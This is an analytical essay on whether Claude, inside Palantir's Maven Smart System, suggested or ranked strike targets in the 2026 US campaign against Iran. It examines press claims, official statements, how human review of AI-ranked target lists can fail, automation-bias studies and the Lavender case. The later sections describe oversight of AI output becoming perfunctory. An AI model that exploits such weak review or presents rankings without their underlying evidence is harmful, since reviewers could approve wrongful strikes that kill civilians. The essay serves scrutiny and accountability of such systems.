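The first day had the highest target count and relied most on earlier planning. IANS (2026) reported that Caine called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" and said that long-range weapons had hit hundreds of preplanned targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who said that CENTCOM maintains a list of fixed targets in Iran that the United States has compiled over decades. He writes that AI is for now mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets. The total number of targets hit does not distinguish a headquarters that an analyst listed ten years ago from a launcher that a vision model found that morning.

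Software can also increase the number of targets struck without finding new ones. If it matches weapons to known targets faster, or reduces the work of writing a tasking order, more aircraft can leave with orders each day. Sending more aircraft also increases the number of targets struck.

The total is even less informative about ranking. If a command had 1,000 targets and struck all of them within a day, reversing the list would change which ones it hit in the morning, but the total would still be 1,000. Seeing the effect of a ranking would require knowing the order of the strikes and which targets forces left alone when aircraft or weapons ran short, and CENTCOM's fact sheets include neither.

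Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in *How the military is using AI in war* that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. CENTCOM's total for the first 13 days averages about 460 targets struck a day. If Montgomery's figure of 1,000 is right, forces were not striking more than half of each day's potential targets, and a person or a system was choosing which ones to strike.

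The Washington Examiner merged the two kinds of number. Citing the Post's report, it referred to "1,000 first week targets selected and sorted by their military value". The Post's sources had said that the software suggested hundreds of targets during planning. The published extracts do not show how many of these were new to CENTCOM or how many it later struck.

Some later evidence suggests that new targets were harder to find than the claims for the software implied. O'Connor recounts that, according to Axios's sources, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". This also suggests that the figure of 5,000 targets a day in Manson's book refers to how many targets could be processed, most of which the staff already knew about.

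### Did Claude recommend targets?

Later in March, several writers objected that the coverage had greatly overstated Claude's role. Defense One, drawing on Joshi, described Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and AI models, and said it "does not directly provide targeting recommendations". The historian Kevin Baker went further in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (2026), writing that no language model detects targets, processes radar or matches weapons to targets, and that Claude adds a way for analysts to search and summarise intelligence reports in plain English. A source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News much the same and said that targeting remained "human-driven".

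The Post's two sources gave a different account, as did the people who told the Journal that CENTCOM used Claude for target identification. ABC 17 News later carried a report in which multiple sources familiar with US operations said tools like Claude had sifted data "to flag potential targets to strike for commanders".

The objectors know less about the system than their conclusions suggest. In the longer version of the Defense One article, Forecast International calls its picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative" and admits that how Claude coordinates the other modules is unspecified. Defense One's version omits both caveats. Baker acknowledges that he worked from public material such as product demonstrations and conference talks. He and Defense One both stress, correctly, that Maven could combine data and support strikes before it had a language model. But this only shows that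 Maven can run without Claude. Staff may still have given Claude important work once they had it.

The Post's sentence is also ambiguous about Claude's role, because its subject is Maven, which includes vision models, databases and a program that recommends weapons, as well as Claude. If a vision model found a missile launcher, a database supplied the coordinates and Claude wrote the summary that an officer read, it would still be accurate to say that "Maven, powered by Claude," had suggested a target. Claude would then have been the add-on that Defense One describes.

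The available information about the software supports the objectors on images, which the vision models handle. Precise coordinates would most likely also come from imagery or an existing database, and a language model would only copy them.

With text, though, the difference between summarizing and suggesting targets is less clear. An intercepted message might mention that a unit has moved into a certain warehouse. If Claude reads thousands of such messages and lists the warehouses, it has suggested possible targets, even if its users call the list a summary. Similarly, an officer who asks for a summary of the ten most active missile bases gets a ranked list. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the same work.

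One of Palantir's examples is also hard to reconcile with Defense One's flat denial. According to CSIS, a March 2026 Palantir blog post described MSS passing detections from drone sensors to an AI agent, which then recommended possible next steps. Palantir was advertising its product, and a next step could be as harmless as another surveillance flight. But the software evidently allows a language model to make recommendations from targeting data.

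The Post's account of target ranking is hard to check because public descriptions of MSS mostly concern the ranking of other things, such as weapons. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, lists prioritising courses of action among the tasks that AI supports. Albergotti writes that MSS can suggest targets and help rank priorities, but those priorities concern how to hit a target, including fuel and munitions.

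The Post reported that the system prioritised targets "according to importance". That would be an odd way to describe a choice between two aircraft, so it is unlikely that the Post's sources had seen a ranking of weapons and described it loosely. If the system did rank targets by importance, either Claude or a scoring formula that used analysts' ratings could have produced the ranking.

The Post's two unnamed sources remain the best evidence on ranking, because the objectors describe Claude's role only in general terms and cite no one who watched the staff set priorities. The sources' account makes it likely that MSS ranked targets before the war, but it doesn't show that Claude did the ranking.

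### What evidence would decide it

Records from the software could settle most of the dispute. If the Pentagon kept logs of the prompts and answers, investigators could see what officers asked for and compare each answer with the target list at that moment. They could then tell whether Claude suggested new sites or ranked those already on the list. The list's editing history would show whether staff adopted Claude's order, and the times of the strikes would show whether forces followed it.

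The planned removal of Claude offers a rougher test. If staff switched Claude off before connecting another language model, and MSS kept suggesting and ranking targets as before, some other part of the system must have been doing that work. Testimony from the officers who maintained the list would also help, especially if they could say which tool they had open when they set the priorities.

None of this was public in March, and senior members of Congress did not know it either. Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they did not clearly understand how the military was using AI in the war, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. "My plate is full already," said the chairman, Mike Rogers. "I'm not looking for detail like that."

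## What the Pentagon official said on 12 March 2026

An unnamed Defense Department official told James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review how an officer would ask for a ranking of targets. O'Donnell published the account on 12 March as *A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*. The Washington Post's two sources had said that software ranked targets before the war, but the published extracts do not cover how an officer would ask for a ranking.

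### The official's example

In the official's example, someone might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system that the Pentagon is fielding for classified settings. People might then ask the system to analyse the information and prioritise the targets, taking into account factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would be responsible for checking the results. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) reprints the main passage.

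O'Donnell identified the official only as someone with knowledge of the matter. The official spoke on background, which means a reporter may publish the information but not the official's name. Readers can't tell whether the official runs the system, uses it or has only heard it described.

The Post's sources had described an order based on importance, but the official's example also mentioned aircraft, which makes the order depend on what is practical at the moment as well. Suppose a command has one free pair of jets and two new targets, a headquarters 90 minutes' flight away and a mobile launcher ten minutes away. The headquarters may matter more, but the launcher could well come first, because it may drive off before the jets get back from the headquarters.

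This detail also suggests that the official may have been thinking more of targets that turn up at short notice than of the long list behind the next tasking order. Aircraft's current positions matter mostly for strikes in the next hour or two. Staff lock the daily prioritised list 36 hours before the day of the strikes, and an aircraft's position at the time of planning has little bearing on where it will be then.

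A model can take aircraft into account only if someone connects it to data about them. According to CSET's summary of their study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see access to data, more than software, as the main obstacle to using AI in planning daily air operations. Much of the data exists only within individual units, often in slides or custom spreadsheets. If a chatbot receives aircraft positions that are an hour old, it will rank targets using those positions, and its answer may look no different from one based on current data.

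O'Donnell added that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok could "in theory" be used this way in the future, since both companies had recently reached agreements covering classified settings. OpenAI had announced its agreement on 28 February, the day the war began. Claude was already in the Maven Smart System (MSS), but the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on the model's use, and Trump had given agencies six months to stop using it. O'Donnell's comment describes ChatGPT and Grok as possible successors to Claude and is not evidence that either was ranking targets in March.

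The official called the procedure an example of how things might work, and would neither confirm nor deny that it matched current use. Officials often answer questions about classified systems this way whether or not the questioner has guessed right, so we can learn almost nothing from the refusal. Some commentators nonetheless read such silences as admissions. Bivens, in *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, argued that Maven must have played a part in the 28 February strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, because officials would otherwise have denied it.

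The example shows that somebody inside the department considered ranking targets a realistic job for a chatbot, though the official did not say that anyone had used one that way. Palantir's demonstration videos had not shown a chatbot ranking targets, at least according to published accounts.

### "Might" and "is reducing"

The official also said, in the present tense, that generative AI is reducing the time targeting takes. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, in which the use of such a tool is only a possibility.

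There are a few ways to reconcile the two statements:

- Generative AI was already saving time on other work, such as searching and summarising intelligence reports, while ranking was still only a possibility.
- Officers already used Claude for ranking, and "might" referred to the newer system that the Pentagon was fielding.
- Ranking by chatbot was current practice, and the official presented it as hypothetical to avoid disclosing classified information.

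The first reading requires the fewest assumptions. Even the writers who thought the press had exaggerated Claude's role agreed that it helped analysts search and summarise. But the conversation was about prioritising targets, and it would be a little odd for the official to switch to summaries without saying so. The second reading fits the Post's account and the timing of Claude's removal. I don't think the wording is enough to tell which reading is right, and O'Donnell did not claim that it was.

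O'Donnell asked how much time the software saves if people have to double-check its output, but the official gave no details. The answer depends mostly on how long the checking takes. In an invented example, staff need three hours to rank 300 targets by hand, and a chatbot does it in one minute. If an officer then spends 30 seconds checking each entry, the check takes two and a half hours and the chatbot saves only 29 minutes. At five seconds an entry, the check takes 25 minutes and the saving rises to more than two and a half hours.

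A claim that AI has made targeting faster is therefore incomplete unless it includes checking time. For the fivefold gain in Manson's book, it is unclear from the published summaries whether the figure of 5,000 targets a day includes time for a person to look at each one.

### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to check than a map

O'Donnell's main technical point was that a chatbot's output is easier to access but harder to verify than the data in Maven's older interface, a map that required users to inspect and interpret the data themselves.

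A user considering a target on the map sees the image, with the detected object boxed and any no-strike zones outlined. The user has to look at some of the evidence to operate the software, so someone might notice if the box surrounds a school bus.

A chatbot might instead return a line of text that ranks a vehicle depot fourth because it supports missile units and aircraft are close by. To check the three or four claims in that line, an officer would have to open the depot's record, find out how old the image is, look at the no-strike list and confirm where the aircraft are. These checks aren't especially difficult, but the officer can read the line and move on without making them, which was harder to do with the map.

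The map and the chatbot differ less than this suggests. The map did not guarantee careful inspection either, since an officer in Manson's book rapidly accepted one detection after another. A chatbot can also be used together with the map. In Palantir's 2023 video, the operator typed a request and got a satellite image with the enemy tank marked on it, so the text and the evidence appeared together. A ranked list could link each entry to its image and record, and an officer who followed the links could check a target about as well as one who started from the map.

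That would still leave the order unverified. An image can show that an object is a missile launcher, but not that the launcher should come before a fuel depot, because that depends on the commander's aims and on the other targets in the list. The map never gave users a way to verify priorities, so a chatbot doesn't take one away. But officers who receive a sorted list don't have to weigh the targets against one another, as they would if they sorted it by hand.

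### What officials said under their own names

Three officials spoke publicly about AI and the military between 11 and 13 March. All praised the technology, and one demonstrated it in detail.

Admiral Brad Cooper spoke first, in a video in which he promised that people would make the final decisions on strikes and said AI had saved hours or days of work. U.S. Central Command's official record, *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), dates the video 11 March and lists its length as a little over five minutes. Cooper did not specify which work AI had sped up, and DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any of the systems.

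Cooper came closest to describing ranking when he said that the tools sift data so that leaders can "cut through the noise". Such software prioritises information by determining what a commander sees first, but Cooper did not say that it also prioritised strikes. His promise about final decisions would still hold if a commander approved each strike in whatever order the software had proposed.

Cooper's wording was looser five weeks later. He said at a Pentagon briefing that teams were using AI "every single day" and that humans were "always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A person can be in the loop without making the decision, for example by entering the data or passing on the result.

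The Washington Examiner observed that CENTCOM's published lists of the forces in the campaign left out Maven but included a note about "special capabilities we can't list here!"

Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, gave the most detailed statement on the day O'Donnell's article appeared. In a talk at the AIPCon 9 conference, which Palantir (2026) had announced for Thursday 12 March, he showed how MSS takes a target from detection to strike.

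Business Insider's report, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), describes him narrowing the potential targets to one car in a car park. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, and the detection became an entry in the targeting workflow. The entry then went onto a board with columns. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a set of notes with a transcript, lists these as deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. In military usage, deliberate targets are planned in advance and dynamic ones come up during operations. The columns sort targets by type and stage of work, and nothing in the notes suggests that they also rank them.

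Next, the software identified what Stanley called "the best asset" for striking the car. Users could change the criteria it used to compare the candidates. The top match was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds away.

Stanley's demonstration therefore confirms, on the record, that MSS can recommend which unit should strike a chosen target. It doesn't show whether MSS can rank a target list, because only one car was left when the recommender ran. Stanley mentions neither a language model nor Iran in Flecto's transcript, which seems to be slightly loose in places, and a machine gun firing at a parked car is weak evidence about an air campaign. Business Insider added that it had not independently confirmed Maven's use in Operation Epic Fury. Stanley did later connect AI with the strikes on Iran, in a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic.

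He gave no figure for the time saved either, saying only that targeting had once taken hours and that the time had fallen significantly. Earlier in the talk he had listed nine questions to ask about any AI project, including how much human input it removes and how the team measures success. *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*, heise online's report on the conference, found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures that speakers presented there.

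Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, spoke the next morning, 13 March, at a briefing the Pentagon had scheduled for 8 a.m. (Department of War, 2026). According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he said that the United States was employing "every tool of AI, of cyber, of space", together with electronic warfare and defences against drones, and was "blinding, confusing and deceiving our enemy".

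Hegseth's remark confirms that US forces were using AI in the war, which CENTCOM's spokesman had already said on 5 March. The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth Admits They’re Using AI in Iran War* presented it as an admission, though Hegseth was plainly boasting. The remark provides almost no evidence about whether AI ranked targets, because he named no tool or task, and the purposes he gave, blinding and deceiving the enemy, have little to do with ranking.

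Elsewhere in the briefing, Hegseth said that fighters and bombers were over Iran all day, "picking targets as they choose", and he credited improving intelligence. He probably did not mean literally that aircrews set many of the priorities themselves, because crews usually fly with assigned targets or get them from a controller. The reporters in the transcript asked about the Strait of Hormuz, casualties and the school strike, but not about which AI tools the military was using or what for.

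### How "might" became "is"

Within two days, websites that summarise technology news were reporting the official's example as fact. The clearest cases are ScatterAI's *Pentagon Confirms AI Chatbots Will Rank Kill Lists* (2026) and Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*. AIStart's *US Military Explores AI Chatbots for Target Recommendation* (2026) left open whether chatbots were being used this way, but described the safeguard as stronger than the official had.

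| What O'Donnell reported | What the retelling said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The military "might use" generative AI to rank targets | The Pentagon "confirms" that chatbots "will" do so | ScatterAI |
| A list "might be fed" into the system | A list "is fed" into the system | Developments Today |
| The official would not confirm or deny current use | Generative AI "is being used" in the campaign against Iran | Developments Today |
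| People would check the results | Recommendations "would undergo rigorous human vetting" | AIStart |

ScatterAI also called the official's framing "operational, not aspirational", which is nearly the reverse of what the official said. Both ScatterAI and AIStart added the word "senior" to their descriptions of the official. Developments Today added mission objectives and available intelligence to the factors that the model would weigh. These are sensible guesses about how a ranking would work, but Developments Today attributed them to the official.

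Genetic Literacy Project made a milder version of the same mistake. It wrote in its headline that the Pentagon was "nearing" the use of "untested" AI, although the official had given no timetable. The excerpt underneath keeps every "might" and includes the refusal to confirm or deny, so anyone who reads past the headline can correct the mistake.

Better-established publications did this too. In its May article, the Arms Control Association stated, without giving a source, that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate target lists and "rank them by strategic importance". It also said that senior US officials had described the Pentagon relying on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. The two officials it quotes on the software, Stanley and Cooper, did not mention top-priority targets in the talk and the video that the article draws on.

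The ranking claim in that article may well be right, since it resembles what the Post's sources said. But a reader who searches for the subject now finds several pages that seem to confirm it independently. ScatterAI, Developments Today, AIStart and Genetic Literacy Project all drew on O'Donnell's article, so on this point they share one source, an official who would not say whether such ranking was happening.

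## What human review of a ranked list can and cannot catch

The official quoted on 12 March said people would check a chatbot's ranking. Hegseth later gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a broader assurance, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies*, a May CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs. Neither explained what the checking involves. Before approving a strike, a reviewer has to answer at least four questions, and a ranked list mostly helps with one.

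### Four checks behind one approval

| Check | What the reviewer needs | What a ranked list supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record true and current? | Dated images, the original intelligence, recent reports on who uses the site | A name and perhaps a short description |
| Is the place lawful to attack? | Its present military use, the no-strike list, legal advice | Nothing, unless the software also compares the list with the no-strike list |
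| Is the order sensible? | The commander's aims, the other targets, the aircraft and weapons available | The order, and perhaps a reason for each position |
| Is the strike worth its expected harm? | The weapon, the time of the attack, an estimate of who will be nearby, the military gain | A rough hint of the gain, and nothing about the harm |

The last column applies to a plain list with a line of explanation for each target. Software could add more information to each entry, such as the latest image and its date.

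The other three checks rely on the first. If a record describes a clinic as a barracks, the lawyer will assess an attack on a barracks, the planner will judge how urgent it is to hit a barracks, and the estimate of civilian harm will leave out the patients. Reviewers may do all three checks carefully and still approve the strike.

The fourth check often has to wait until after the ranking. The harm from bombing an office block depends on the size of the bomb and the time of day, and staff may not have settled either when they rank the targets. The gain from a strike can also depend on earlier strikes. Destroying a third radar station may achieve little if the first two strikes have already disabled the network.

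A person who only reads the list can catch some mistakes. She might notice a duplicate, a target that aircraft destroyed yesterday, a site with "hospital" in its name, or a fuel depot ranked above the launchers that the commander wants hit first. She is less likely to notice that an LLM's order is unstable, because she normally sees only one version.

American procedure has long treated the accuracy of a target's record as a separate task. In a 2016 manual, the Joint Chiefs warned in bold type that poor "due diligence in target development" can have "negative strategic repercussions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. Analysts check the records when they build the target list. A later review of the ranking does not repeat that check unless someone reopens the records.

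### One false record in a list of four

Suppose a command has four possible targets, and its record for one of them is two years out of date. An LLM ranks the targets once for a commander who wants to weaken air defences and again for one who wants to hit ground troops.

| Record | What is there now | Rank, air defences | Rank, ground troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar station | Radar station | 1 | 3 |
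| Missile launcher | Missile launcher | 2 | 2 |
| Fuel depot | Fuel depot | 3 | 4 |
| Barracks | A clinic, since the soldiers left | 4 | 1 |

Both rankings are reasonable answers to the commander's question, so a reviewer who checks only whether the order fits the commander's aim would approve either one. But the false record stays on the list however the four targets are ordered. A reviewer can find the error only by checking a recent image or another source that mentions the clinic.

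A target's rank affects how long staff have to find an error in its record. In a hypothetical list of four targets, one is recorded as a barracks but is actually a clinic. Checking a record takes 20 minutes. The first aircraft needs its target in 15 minutes, and the other three need theirs at hourly intervals after that. Staff have more than three hours to discover the clinic if it is ranked fourth, but too little time to finish checking its record if it is ranked first.

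A command can avoid this by checking the records before it ranks the targets, or by releasing no target until its check is complete. The daily planning cycle leaves time for either. The problem is greater for targets that turn up at short notice, and the official may have been thinking of those.

An LLM could also help find the clinic. If the prompt includes a recent report of patients at the site, the model might flag the contradiction, especially if the user asks it to look for contradictions and not only to rank the four targets.

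### How long a reviewer could spend on each target

Manson reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The table shows the average time per target and includes CENTCOM's total for the first 38 days.

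| Targets struck | Time per target for one reviewer working without a break | Reviewers on duty at all times to give each target 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 173 seconds | 11 |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 253 seconds | 8 |

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 person-hours, or about 21 reviewers working at any one time over 24 hours. In eight-hour shifts, the command would need 63 people. That is a modest number for a headquarters running a war, so the pace of the strikes alone does not show that reviews were careless. The figure of 86 seconds per target assumes that one person reviews the whole list in a day, so it is not an estimate of how long any officer spent.

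The number of specialists may be a tighter limit. If a lawyer needs half an hour on each target, the command needs 21 lawyers on duty, and an imagery analyst can't take a lawyer's place. CENTCOM has not published how many lawyers or imagery analysts reviewed targets in the war. Tech Brew reported that AI "apparently" let about 20 people identify the targets in Iran, but that number matches the staffing figure from the Scarlet Dragon exercises and is probably not a count of staff in the war. If 20 people did have to divide the targets on a day like the first, at 30 minutes per target, each would have 25 hours of work.

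Much of the reviewing may also have happened before the war, since Caine said the first strikes included hundreds of preplanned targets. Suppose staff had already examined 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets and needed only five minutes per target to confirm that nothing had changed, while the other 200 still needed the full half hour. The total would fall from 500 person-hours to about 167, which seven reviewers on duty around the clock could complete in a day.

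A five-minute check can rely on an earlier review only if it also uses new information. The earlier review shows that a building was a barracks when someone looked. If the reviewer spends the five minutes confirming that a signature is on file, they won't learn who is in the building today.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics gave this warning. A command can gain only so much speed without cutting the checks. If ranking and checking each take an hour, software that ranks instantly reduces the total from two hours to one, and faster software cannot reduce it further.

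If software makes a share *f* of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. An official in Manson's book claimed a fivefold gain from LLMs, which would require *f* to be at least 0.8. So if staffing stayed the same, either checking took no more than a fifth of staff time before LLMs, or people spent less time checking each target afterwards. The official may also have been describing only one step of the process, in which case the overall gain would be smaller.

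### What happens when people check a machine's advice

Reviewers who have enough time may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this bias to how people divide their attention. The paper adds that LLMs give fluent explanations with their advice, which makes the advice seem more credible.

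*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving the outdated barracks because the software ranked it first. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the software did not flag. An officer might assume that a site is not on the no-strike list because no warning appeared, when the software had never checked the site against the list.

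*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is better evidence of who is likely to over-trust AI than of how often a trained targeting officer would.

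*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected less. In a targeting system, accepting a target may take one click, while rejecting it may require opening the record and writing a reason. If so, the design would push reviewers towards accepting.

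Experts do better, but they too sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, their estimate crossed a 25 percent threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not make these changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

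These specialists had made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, an advantage that an officer reading a ranked list may lack. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. A targeting staff could copy this by having an officer write down her own ten most urgent targets before the software shows its ranking. She could then compare the two lists, though the exercise would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

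The strongest evidence for human review comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. In the studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker. The survey's subgroups add up to ten studies, not nine, so one count is off, but the pattern is clear enough.

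Targeting officers are experts with a great deal at stake, so experiments on online workers probably overstate how easily they would defer to a machine. But in studies of experts, the participants usually have the evidence in front of them. The specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* could look at the tissue, whereas an officer with a ranked list sees the evidence behind it only if the software shows it or she finds it herself.

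According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from the software can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can quickly check a dated image, but checking a target's position in the order is nearly as much work as ranking the whole list. An explanation of a target's rank is therefore more likely to persuade an officer than to help her check it.

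### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed public account of rushed human review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample by hand and knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

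If these figures are right, the check could hardly have lowered the error rate. In 1,000 names, about 100 would be wrong. A 20-second check of each person's sex would remove women whom the system had marked by mistake, but not men who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the legal requirements. The officers were anonymous, and the military had an interest in denying their account. Without logs from the system, outsiders cannot establish how long the typical review took.

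Several later accounts nonetheless present the weak review as fact. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* says Israeli forces "largely ignored" the 10 percent rate, and quotes the researcher Brianna Rosen calling human reviews of machine decisions "essentially perfunctory". The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites media investigations that found Israeli analysts were under immense pressure to approve targets quickly. A commentator in GZERO Media said operators accepted recommendations "pretty uncritically" after the military had tested the system and was satisfied with its margin of error.

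That last remark describes a mistake that could happen anywhere. A test on a sample can show that a system is right nine times out of ten, but not which entries are wrong. Reviewers who skip individual checks because of the test are accepting that about 10 percent of the entries will be wrong.

Comparisons with the American campaign need some care because Lavender marked people, while the target list in Iran consisted largely of buildings, launchers and ships, which are easier to recognise from above. There is also no public evidence that American reviewers spent 20 seconds on a target. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a former Navy intelligence officer, classes both Claude and Lavender as decision support, but argues that such systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, in which case one army's use of a tool would be a poor guide to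 another's.

According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one of Israel's systems could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. That is roughly a 700-fold increase. Unless the number of reviewers also grows, or most of the new targets go unused, each target gets less attention from reviewers.

### What AI can add to the checking

AI can also make review more thorough. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. He supports using AI in target selection for this reason. Software that reads every report might find one that analysts had no time to read, such as a report that families have moved into a barracks.

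Colonel Cukor's estimate of how analysts once divided their time supports the same point. If they spent 97 percent of it assembling data, half an hour on a target included 54 seconds of analysis. If software cut the assembly to 15 minutes, they would have the other 15 to think about the target.

Software could also run checks that people tend to skip when tired. It could compare every entry with the latest no-strike list, flag every record whose newest image is more than a month old, and search recent reports for signs of civilians. It would check the thousandth target as thoroughly as the first. These checks help test whether the record is accurate, which ranking does not do, and an ordinary program can do the first two without a language model.

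The benefit depends on how a command uses the time the software saves. With the same software, 20 people can examine 100 targets more thoroughly or push 1,000 through at the old standard or a lower one. American officials and officers have mostly described the gain as speed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Speed is plainly good for a warning, since a false alarm usually only makes a pilot take a detour, but a false entry on a target list can lead to a strike that kills the people in a building.

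In a Washington Institute article published on 2 November 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force accepts that AI gave American forces a real advantage. She argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation, because failing to do so can have harmful operational or strategic consequences. Brennan writes that Maven identified and prioritised targets, with Claude as a "reasoning layer", but she cites an opinion article for this, so her account adds little to the earlier evidence on ranking.

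To know when to question a recommendation, an officer needs some sign that it may be wrong, such as an old image or two sources that disagree about who uses a building. A ranked list tends to leave out these signs, because each target gets a single line whether its record is doubtful or solid. Officers could better judge when to question a recommendation if every line showed the date of the last confirmation and any conflicting reports.

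Ranking also changes which decisions reach a person. A paper from the National Defense University describes how people can shift from making decisions to supervising them when AI prioritises and filters the options first. An officer who sorts 300 targets herself has to consider all of them. If software shows her the first 20, she keeps full authority over those but may never look at number 21, even though nobody took that decision away from her.

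A guest commentary for RUSI proposes moving human judgment to an earlier point, when people have full information and no time pressure. This makes sense for the many decisions that lawyers and commanders can settle before a war, such as which kinds of target matter most, how much civilian harm they will accept, and which places are off limits. But somebody still has to check shortly before a strike whether a building is still a barracks, so early judgment would reduce the work done under time pressure without removing it.

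### What the rules require

The oldest rule applies to the attack itself, whether or not a computer suggested it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, requires forces to take "feasible precautions to verify" that what they plan to attack is a military objective. This corresponds to the first two checks. The fourth corresponds to the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law does not require a particular order of attack, so it leaves the one check that a ranking helps with mostly to the commander.

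"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so it doesn't set a fixed time for a check. A very quick check may be all that is feasible when a launcher is about to fire. But a commander can usually wait a day before striking a building that has stood in the same place for 20 years, so a shortage of time there results largely from the pace the commander chose.

AI may also raise the legal standard, because if software can compare every target with last week's images in a few minutes, it is harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible. This is an inference from the wording of the duty and is not settled law.

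The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the phrase came from the 2012 version, and criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying it when it updated the directive.

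This sentence requires the system to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. It does not specify how long a person must look at a target or what they must look at. A separate paragraph requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to act "with appropriate care". The Brennan Center notes that broader human input into where and how to use a weapon may be enough to meet the standard.

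The directive probably does not cover a chatbot that only ranks targets. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and MSS with an LLM is planning software that does not fire weapons. This is somewhat arguable because the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes a weapon's related equipment. But treating every planning tool as part of a weapon would be a very broad reading of that definition.

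Even for weapons, the directive lets software prioritize targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes one that handles "prioritizing selected targets", as long as an operator still decides which targets to engage. Just Security roughly equates this category with a "human in the loop". Such weapons do not need the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous ones.

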